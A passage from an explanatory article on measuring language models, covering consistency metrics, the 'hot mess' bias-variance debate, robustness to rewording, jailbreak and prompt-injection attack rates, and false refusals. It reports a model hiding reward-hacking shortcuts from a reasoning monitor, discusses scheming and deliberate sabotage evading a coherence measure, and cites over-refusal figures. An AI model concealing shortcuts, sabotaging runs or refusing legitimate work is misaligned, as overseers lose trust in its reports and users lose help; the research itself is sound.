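If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone counting suspicious words would have concluded that the model was cheating less. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, such words remained about as frequent throughout, which supports the view that the penalty caused the change. The experiment was small and not part of any released model, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

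Models also differ in how well they follow instructions about what to write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability, and that Gemini models generally score higher than OpenAI's. Nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, because the benchmark did not yet exist. A high score weakens the argument that a model could not keep a plan out of its written reasoning, though it does not mean that the model hides anything.

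## Consistency across repeated attempts, and random versus systematic errors

Asking a model again can fix an occasional error but not one it repeats, so researchers who measure consistency try to separate the two.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise repeated attempts. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a model's long-run success rate on a question is p and its attempts are independent, then

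pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k and pass^k both equal p when k is 1. Each further attempt adds a chance to succeed, which raises pass@k, and a chance to fail, which lowers pass^k. At a success rate of 90%, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 66%, while pass@16 is practically 100% and pass^16 is 19%.

Testers do not know p, so they run n attempts, count the c correct ones, and consider every way of picking k of the n attempts. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things from a (zero when b is larger than a), then

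pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a model gets a question right in five of six attempts and k is 4. There are 15 ways to pick four attempts, and 5 of them avoid the failure, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33. pass@4 is 1, because any four attempts include a success. This counting method gives the right value on average. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 0.48 for pass^4, but that shortcut tends to overestimate it.

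| Correct answers out of six | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@4 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pass^4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 1 |

If a model answers a question correctly in three of six attempts, the question gets the highest possible pass@4 and the lowest possible pass^4, because any four of those attempts include both a success and a failure. pass@k suits work where a reliable checker can identify a correct answer, as Lean does with proofs, while pass^k suits work where people use every result unchecked.

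### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) used these measures to test 18 models on tasks that most people find easy. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that test the same skill with different names, wording or pictures, and often have a different answer. Images appear in 79 of the families. Each model answered every prompt six times without search or other tools, giving 3,264 answers per model.

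The researchers, all at Google, started from models' elementary mistakes that people had posted on social media and wrote new prompts to test the same skills. They kept a prompt only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if reviewers agreed that it was easy to explain, solvable with common sense, and surprising for an advanced model to fail. Each variant had to cause an error in at least one of seven models. That left 315 families. Four people then tried each original prompt, and the team dropped 64 families in which fewer than three people solved it. It dropped another 115 after checking for ambiguous prompts, wrong answer keys and unfaithful variants.

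The scores therefore do not measure how often models fail at everyday requests. But the filter is much weaker than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, because a prompt qualified if just one model made one mistake on it, and 16 of the 18 tested models were released after the team had finished writing.

People answered 90.8% of the retained original prompts correctly, typically in about a minute. Their accuracy was 80.3% before the team removed the prompts that people found hard, so selection affects this figure too. The volunteers had no calculators. They tried each prompt once and never saw the variants, so there is no human pass^4 to compare with the models'. If human errors were independent, a person with 90.8% accuracy would give 16 right answers in a row only 21% of the time. The benchmark is therefore poor evidence that models are less consistent than people. On a single attempt, 12 of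 the 18 models beat 90.8%.

The table gives results for eight of the models at their highest tested reasoning effort. The last two columns cover all 16 attempts at a family, four for each prompt. The first of these columns gives the model's single-attempt accuracy raised to the 16th power.

| Model | One attempt (pass@1) | At least one of four (pass@4) | All four (pass^4) | All 16, if errors were independent | All 16, observed |
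|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 65% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 59% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 59% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 23% | 63.0% |
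| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

Small differences in accuracy become large when every attempt has to succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one attempt and 29.4 points behind when all 16 attempts must succeed. Refusals account for 4.4 of those 29.4 points, because Opus declined to answer 1.6% of the time and Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure. The figures in the last column are uncertain by about 4 points either way for Astra and 8 for Opus, because there are only 136 families.

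Every model gets all 16 attempts right more often than it would if its errors were independent. With independent errors, GPT-6.2 Astra would complete 70% of families (0.978^16), but it completes 92.4% because its errors cluster on a few prompts. Its pass@4 and pass^4 are almost equal, so it must get nearly every prompt either right every time or wrong every time. Astra fails all four attempts on 2.1% of the prompts, or about 11 of 544. If those 11 prompts belong to different families, Astra fails 8% of families and completes 92%, very close to the observed result.

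Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail elementary tasks for lack of capability, since they solve practically every task family at least once. That test is generous, because a model passes with one success in 16 attempts at four different prompts. Astra's failures are consistent, as there are about 11 prompts that it would keep failing however often someone asked. The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, does fluctuate, with a gap of 31 points between its pass@4 and its pass^4. Averaged over all the models, prompts that a model never solved account for about half of the shortfall on 16 attempts, and prompts with mixed results account for the other half.

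A user who sees a model fail on one prompt learns little about which similar prompts it will also fail on. Gemini 4 Carbon completes 80.5% of prompt families, close to the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four prompts in a family were independent. For each of the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model fails on only one prompt and solves the other three on all six attempts.

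Different models, however, often fail on the same prompt. Two or more models failed at least once in 122 families, and in 83 of these a single prompt accounted for at least half of all failed attempts. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, compared with 11 in 324 for the other three prompts combined. A wrong answer key probably doesn't explain this pattern, since the models reached the official answer 30 times and a separate audit found that only 3% of all wrong answers were possibly correct. Because models share failures, a second model is a weaker check on the first than its accuracy suggests, and this becomes a wider problem when many organisations depend on similar models.

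### Vision and reasoning effort

Visual perception errors make up 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the prompts contain an image. The most common mistakes are misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). These shares are approximate because Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, assigned the causes, but a second model agreed with it in 84% of cases. In 40% of the cases examined, the answer was nearly right, either off by one or wrong in a single element.

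People and models found different kinds of prompts hard. On the full set of candidate prompts, people were most accurate on pictures (84%) and least accurate on arithmetic and rule-following (76%). Models showed the reverse pattern, with 83% on pictures and 98% on arithmetic and rule-following. A model's mistake that looks absurd to a person may therefore be on a question that is relatively hard for models.

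Longer reasoning helped mostly with text and symbols. The table shows the percentage of families in which all 16 attempts succeeded, at low effort and at the highest effort tested.

| Model | All families, low | All families, highest | Maths and rules, low | Maths and rules, highest | Vision, low | Vision, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74.3 | 92.4 | 57.2 | 98.3 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
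| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.1 | 80.5 | 55.1 | 97.5 | 66.8 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 86.8 | 85.8 | 95.8 | 97.5 | 81.8 | 77.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65.5 | 73.7 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 62.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.3 | 67.6 | 43.9 | 85.3 | 35.9 | 55.7 |

Across all 18 models, the extra effort added an average of 28.5 points on prompts with strict formatting or wording rules, but only 1.9 points on counting objects in pictures. If a model has misperceived the picture, further reasoning mostly builds on the same mistake. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was an exception, gaining about 20 points on vision. Gemini 4 Neon gained nothing overall, although it already wrote far more at low effort than most of the other models.

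Reasoning for longer removed most of GPT-6.2 Astra's occasional errors but left the number of prompts it failed on all four attempts about the same. Its pass^4 rose from 90.7% to 97.5%, while its pass@4 was 97.9% at both levels of effort. It needed very little extra text, using an average of 204 reasoning tokens at the higher effort and 14 at the lower.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Statisticians have a standard way to separate the repeated part of an error from the part that changes between attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied it to language models. Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the right one, and variance is how widely individual attempts scatter around that average. For a pass/fail task with a success rate of p,

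error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

and the last two add up to the first. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

where the sums run over all the tasks in a test. Suppose that two models each take a test of ten tasks. Model E always passes eight and always fails two. Model F has an 80% chance of passing each of the ten.

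| Measure | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Average bias² | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Average variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 80% |
| pass@4 | 80% | 99.8% |
| pass^4 | 80% | 41% |

Model E is the better choice for users who can find out which tasks it fails and avoid using it for those, while Model F is better for users who can tell whether a result is good and retry if it isn't.

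For multiple-choice questions, the calculation uses all the options. Let f be the list of probabilities that the model gives to the options on one attempt, f̄ the average of these lists over many attempts, and y a list with 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. One version extends the Brier score:

average of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + average of ‖f̄ − f‖²

The notation ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared differences across the options. The first term on the right is bias² and the second is variance. If a model always picks the same wrong option out of four, the error is 2 and all of it is bias. If it picks evenly among the three wrong options, the error is still 2, but bias² is 4/3 and variance is 2/3, so error-incoherence is 33%. Hägele and colleagues based their main results on Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and found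 the same patterns with the Brier version.

The scores on Humanity's First Exam imply an error-incoherence below 10% for GPT-6.2 Astra, because nearly all its wrong answers come from prompts that it practically never solves. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, nearly half or more of the wrong answers come from prompts that it solved at least once. The strongest model therefore makes the most systematic errors on these simple tasks.

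### Effects of reasoning length, model size and averaging

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, all from 2025. The tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 software repairs graded by automatic tests (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. Models usually answered each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance there reflects sensitivity to the prompt as well as random sampling.

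Their clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model wrote more reasoning on average. On the software repairs, it rose with the number of actions. For the safety questions without fixed answer options, they converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and these varied more when the reasoning was longer.

Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty might explain the whole pattern. To control for this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those with more and those with less reasoning than the median. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation. A short plausible argument may be able to justify only one or two of a question's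 options, while a long one can justify more. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering, so the correlation would not show that long reasoning makes a model erratic.

The evidence on model size is mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. On easy MMLU questions, their remaining errors were also more systematic, which matches the pattern in Humanity's First Exam. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, but Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy.

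Two other experiments gave a clearer upward trend but have less to do with language models in use. In one, the researchers trained small models from scratch to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so a growing share of the remaining error was variance. The models had apparently learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to follow the steps towards it consistently, over thousands of steps. The other was a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. However, the survey measured opinions about coherence in a loose, everyday sense, not the share of error that comes from variance.

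Giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for all the models except Sonnet 4. This need not contradict the result on length, because the two comparisons differ. An unusually long attempt at a given budget may be a sign that the model is struggling, whereas a larger budget lets it go back and correct mistakes on every attempt. Hägele and colleagues consider such corrections the likely cause but did not test this.

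Ensembling, or averaging several attempts, reduces variance more predictably. The researchers gave each GPQA question to o4-mini 320 times and averaged the probabilities from groups of up to 32 attempts. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias did not change. If a model starts with a bias² of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, averaging four attempts cuts the variance to 0.04 and the error from 0.20 to 0.08. Averaging 16 cuts the variance to 0.01 and the error to 0.05, but no number of attempts can bring the error below 0.04. The attempts must also not affect one another, which is impossible once an agent has sent a payment or deleted a file.

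### The inference to "industrial accidents"

Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In a blog post, they describe failures on harder tasks as "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment".

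Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it does not measure the amount of harm. Suppose an older model has a bias² of 0.10 and a variance of 0.10, and its successor has a bias² of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04. Error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, even though total error falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and variance falls by more than half. The newer model would cause fewer accidents of every kind. To predict more accidents, one would have to know how total error changes as people give models longer and riskier work.

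The measure also depends on a defined target, because bias is the distance from the right result. In the science questions, bias means repeatedly picking a wrong option, most likely because the model lacks some knowledge, which is different from repeatedly pursuing a harmful aim. *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a 2026 critique by the LessWrong user RobertM, makes this objection and argues that results on such tasks cannot be extrapolated to superintelligent systems. A member of the paper's team replied that measured trends in the components of error are a better guide to such systems than thought experiments, since scaling laws from small models have often held for much larger ones. This defence is weakened because the trend with size is clear only in the optimiser experiment and the survey, not in the language models that the team tested.

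RobertM also asks why anyone should be reassured by a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The reply was that such a model would at least not pursue the same wrong goal across different copies and at different times, and that a model which schemes against its developers would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about one particular outcome. But this holds only if the model acts on its scheme in every attempt. For a single pass/fail task with success rate p, error-incoherence is p(1 − p) / (1 − p), which equals p. An agent that deliberately sabotages one run in 100 and otherwise succeeds therefore has an error-incoherence of 99%, the same as an agent that fails one run in 100 by accident, because the formula uses only outcomes.

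Hägele and colleagues also argue against applying their prediction too widely. They divide bias into how far a model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. But where developers reward the wrong thing, a model will get closer to that thing as it becomes more capable, so its errors will become more systematic. They therefore conclude that research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model) becomes relatively more important.

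The team has since accepted part of the criticism. One member wrote on LessWrong that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. Another apologised for a hastily written blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. A further reply, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding about long reasoning but objects that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

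The experiments are good evidence that errors vary more between attempts on long tasks, at least in models from 2025, and that averaging or retrying can remove some of these errors. They are weak evidence that future systems will not pursue harmful goals, because no task gave a model a harmful goal to pursue over a long time.

### The same question on different days

Benchmarks usually collect all their attempts within a short period, but people return to a chatbot over weeks. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October, Full Fact's staff examined by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. One of their five criteria was consistency, which required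 materially the same answer over time and when the question was asked in different ways.

The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive ones. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. With 22 questions, the test cannot measure precisely how often such failures happen. It also cannot fully separate random variation from the effects of model updates and new search results. Some changes in an answer are correct because the facts have changed.

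Daily testing can still find errors that a single check would probably miss. If a chatbot has a 3% chance of answering a question wrongly each day, the chance of at least one wrong answer over 70 days is 1 − 0.97^70, or 88%.

Several of the other problems in the report would not have appeared as inconsistency. Some chatbots presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. A chatbot can give the same incomplete answer every day for ten weeks, so Full Fact's staff had to compare the answers with the correct rules to find these errors.

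## Robustness to changed conditions and hostile inputs

A robustness test deliberately changes something about a task, unlike a consistency test, which repeats the same task. The result is meaningful only if the right answer stays the same or the tester knows how it has changed. In Humanity's First Exam, for example, the variants often have different answers from the original prompts, so each variant needs its own answer key.

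| What changes | How testers produce the change | How they control the meaning | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | People or a language model rewrite the question | Judges compare each rewrite with the original | Average or worst-case accuracy |
| Format and tools | A program adds spaces, reorders options or renames a tool's fields | The content stays the same | Accuracy divided by original accuracy |
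| Surrounding system | A tool returns an error or stops responding | The task stays the same, but the best response may not | Share of runs that recover or report the fault |
| Kind of data | Testers collect questions from a new source or period | They match topic and difficulty as well as they can | Accuracy relative to familiar data |
| Intent | A person or program searches for inputs that cause failure | The right response must stay the same | Share of attacks that succeed |

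Dividing accuracy under changed conditions by original accuracy makes models of different ability comparable. A model that falls from 90% to 81% and one that falls from 50% to 45% both score 0.9. But gains on some questions can cancel losses on others, so a ratio of 1 does not mean that every correct answer stayed correct.

When part of the surrounding system breaks, finishing the task may no longer be the right outcome. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a task would normally need a web search but the search tool is unavailable. A model fails if its final message does not acknowledge that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Ordinary accuracy scoring would have counted a lucky guess as a success and an honest report of the fault as a failure.

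A change in the kind of data is the hardest change to isolate. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) includes two image tests that illustrate this. One pairs each image with a copy in which no pixel value differs by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the object stays the same. The other uses unaltered photographs chosen because they are hard for image classifiers. A low score on those photographs may be due to unfamiliar data, greater difficulty or the selection itself.

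### Average and worst-case accuracy

Suppose models G and H each get 95 of 100 questions right. Testers reword every question in five ways, and both models get 90 right under each rewording. Model G fails on a different ten questions each time, so it fails at least once on 50 questions. Model H always fails on the same ten. The five questions each model originally got wrong are among those it fails when reworded.

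| Measure | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Average accuracy over five rewordings | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy under the worst single rewording | 90% | 90% |
| Questions right in every version | 50% | 90% |
| Questions right in at least one version | 100% | 95% |
| Share of variance due to wording | 89% | 0% |

The last row uses a measure from Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues' *Brittlebench* (2026). If p_i is the share of rewordings of question i that a model gets right, and a is its overall accuracy on them, then

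brittleness = average of p_i(1 − p_i) / (a(1 − a))

For model G, p_i is 0.8 for half the questions and 1 for the rest, which gives 0.08 / 0.09, or 89%. The calculation resembles error-incoherence, but the variation is between wordings instead of between repeated attempts.

"Worst case" can refer to either the third or the fourth row, which helps explain why two recent studies seem to disagree about how fragile models are. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, use the stricter version, which requires every wording of a question to succeed. One language model rewrites each benchmark question, a second discards rewrites that change the answer, and a third marks the tested model's replies. An average of about 20 rewordings per question survive. The scores are

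best case = original accuracy + share of questions wrong originally but right in some rewording

worst case = original accuracy − share of questions right originally but wrong in some rewording

Phi-4, a small open-weight model, scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K questions. Its best case was 99.2% and its worst case was 38.2%. Across eight open-weight models and three benchmarks, the gap between best and worst case averaged 74.7 percentage points.

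Such a low worst-case score can result from a small failure rate on each wording. If a question has 13 rewordings and each has an independent 6.6% chance of causing a failure, a model that scores 93.4% on the original wording will have a worst-case score of about 38%. The worst-case score also depends on how many rewordings testers try. Thakur and colleagues found that answers to 67% of questions switched between right and wrong at least once. Testing one random rewording would have revealed 30% of those questions, and testing five would have revealed 74%.

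Worst-case scoring also magnifies mistakes in checking the rewrites. If 2% of rewrites accidentally change the correct answer and each question has 20 rewrites, about a third of the questions will have at least one faulty rewrite. Thakur and colleagues did not check their rewrites against human judgement. The most damaging type of rewrite, which split a problem into smaller questions, made 49% of previously correct answers wrong. The published example asks about the thickness of four books, but the part of the rewrite shown contains no measurements. Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information, which would be correct if the full rewrite also left out the measurements.

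Stricter checks reduce this risk but may leave only mild rewordings. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a model to rewrite 285 prompts and kept the 262 rewrites that two other models both approved for meaning, constraints and natural English. The four tested models showed no statistically reliable change in behaviour on these rewrites, but this result for careful paraphrases may not hold for every way a user might phrase the question.

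Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models are the most sensitive to wording, because they lose more correct answers than they gain when questions are reworded. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that starts at 93% accuracy can gain at most 7 points but can lose up to 93. Dividing worst-case accuracy by original accuracy reverses the conclusion. On GSM8K, the two most accurate models kept about 40% of their correct answers under every rewording, while the three least accurate kept between 3% and 9%.

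Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, measured the effect of the worst type of change for a whole benchmark, as in the third row of the table. They added typos, extra spaces, irrelevant context and paraphrases to six multiple-choice benchmarks. A language model checked samples of every type, and three experts also checked the changes most likely to affect meaning. In these checks, 99.8% of cases kept all the crucial information. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the worst change of each type, averaged over the benchmarks.

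| Model | Typos and spacing within the text | Characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Size and general ability protected models much more against stray characters around the prompt than against typos. Paraphrases mostly did little harm, although GPT-4o wrote them and may have made some questions easier by tidying the language. A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, which matters for leaderboards where models are only a point or two apart.

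Wording accounted for about half the variance in most of the open-weight models' results and more than a quarter in the commercial models'. These are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version once and could not separate the effect of wording from random variation. Written reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but hardly more robust. It lost 2.4 points under the three most damaging changes to words and spacing, compared with 2.8 without written reasoning. Both commercial models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

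A model's confidence is only a partial guide to which answers will stay correct when the wording changes. Thakur and colleagues used average token probability as a rough measure of confidence. Among answers that were originally correct, 38% of those with low confidence became wrong after rewording, compared with 18.5% of those with high confidence.

### Measuring resistance to attack

In a jailbreak, a user tries to get help that the model's rules forbid. In a prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that it acts against its user. Testers need to know that the model would otherwise have behaved correctly. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, therefore count only items that the model handled correctly before the attack:

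attack success rate = items right before and wrong after the attack / items right before the attack

If a spam filter classifies 950 of 1,000 emails correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 190 of those, the attack success rate is 190 / 950, or 20%. Counting all 240 errors would include the 50 the filter made without the attack. The attack must also leave the correct answer unchanged. Howe and colleagues guaranteed this by design in two tasks and checked samples by hand in the others.

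A fixed set of attacks takes few resources to run and gives every model the same test, but it favours models released after the set was made. OpenAI's static jailbreak test uses prompts that automated attackers wrote to defeat its earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that those models' lower scores are therefore expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that supplied none of GPT-6 Astra's training data. These prompts test whether Astra's defences work beyond familiar examples, but including them does not remove the selection against older models.

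An adaptive attacker sees the model's replies and changes its approach. The result depends on the attacker's effort, which testers measure in attempts, working hours or computation. When they count attempts, the attacker's chance of success is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts works. The defender needs the equivalent of pass^k, the probability of resisting all k, because a single successful attack may be enough to leak a customer's data. On OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If attempts were independent, an attacker would still have a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000.

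Real attempts are not independent, however. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Independent attempts would have reached that second rate after eight tries. Some situations were apparently much easier to attack than others, and about a fifth withstood all 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attempt succeeded even without them, so a single number for the model would have been misleading.

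### False refusals

A model can resist every jailbreak by refusing every request, so a test of resistance needs a matching test of legitimate requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports both kinds of test for coding agents. Each model received 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate but sensitive ones, such as a request to test a website for weaknesses, with every request repeated ten times.

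| Model | Legitimate requests completed | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.7% | 83.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 90.7% |

Opus 5 is the most helpful of the four and the least likely to refuse malicious requests. But the trade-off between helpfulness and refusing malicious requests is not fixed, because Mythos 5 does at least as well as Sonnet 5 on both.

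Even a low rate of false refusal matters because most users are honest. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 security requests are malicious and the other 9,900 resemble the legitimate requests in the test. Mythos 5.1 would refuse about 90 malicious requests and fail to complete about 158 legitimate ones. The test uses sensitive requests, so the failure rate on ordinary requests is probably much lower.

Developers sometimes accept this trade-off deliberately. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in the classifiers that screen Fable 5.1's cybersecurity requests, knowing that they would block some harmless work. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model refuses malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. OpenAI, by contrast, found that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and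 refused fewer harmless ones.

### Model size and the balance between attack and defence

Larger models are not reliably harder to attack unless developers also train them to resist. Howe and colleagues tested this with two families of open-weight models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam and judging film reviews, which made it easy to define a successful attack.

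Larger models do not consistently resist attacks better. On film reviews, an automated attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, increasing the size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made attacks more successful. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference. The results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed, except on a test of refusing harmful requests, where larger models did better. Those models had already received safety training, which Howe and colleagues think explains the difference. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures robustness by the computation an attacker needs, also describes the effect of size alone as inconsistent.

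Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, had a much clearer effect. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall because they used more on each example.

Howe and colleagues then compared the two sides' computation. For a model of fixed size, let D be the computation spent on adversarial training and A the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. Their results roughly follow

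A ∝ D^s, with s below 1

If s were 0.8, for example, doubling the training compute would multiply the compute an attacker needs by only 1.74, so the attacker gains when both sides double their compute. Larger models started from a better position, however, and Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it.

That forecast extrapolates from fairly small classifiers, with one main defence, to models far larger than any tested. The comparison of compute may also be too unfavourable to the defender, because the strongest attack had to be run separately on each input, whereas a developer trains a model only once. On the other hand, training did not protect against every new attack. Larger models kept most of their protection when the hostile text moved somewhat within the input, but no model reliably resisted a bigger change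 of position.

### Longer reasoning

Extra reasoning helps a model resist attacks when its instructions are clear. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training them against the attacks in the study. In one set of tests, the models solved arithmetic problems while an adversary controlled a part of the prompt that the models were told to ignore. An attack succeeded if the model gave a wrong answer the adversary had chosen, such as 42. As reasoning grew longer, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero. The same happened in most tests where a web page contained hostile instructions.

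The improvement was not always steady. When the adversary wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, attacks at first succeeded more often as the model reasoned more, probably because it needed some computation to produce that answer at all. Attackers with direct access to a model's internal representations remained effective if they had enough resources.

An adaptive attacker seeking information for harmful purposes succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules rather than to the model's failure to follow them. Much of the information also had legitimate uses, and even human graders often disagreed about whether an answer broke the policy. But most real safety policies have similar grey areas, so the results on arithmetic are weak evidence about misuse in practice.

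A test with 40 human attackers gave more moderate results. The attackers did not know how long o1-preview was reasoning. They continued at each of five levels of reasoning time until they had found 20 successful prompts, which testers then tried at the other levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
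| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Finding a successful prompt took roughly twice as many attempts at the highest level of reasoning as at the lowest, but the estimate is imprecise because each level had only 20 successes. If attempts were independent, the difference between these two levels would be about two standard errors. The results for the three middle levels were practically the same.

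Later work found that the benefit depends on several conditions. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open-weight models also resist attacks better when they reason for longer. But if attackers can read the reasoning, more of it consistently makes the models less robust. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra computation helps most when the attacked input resembles the training data, and it helps already robust models more than fragile ones. Reasoning therefore adds to adversarial training but is a poor substitute for it.

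### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

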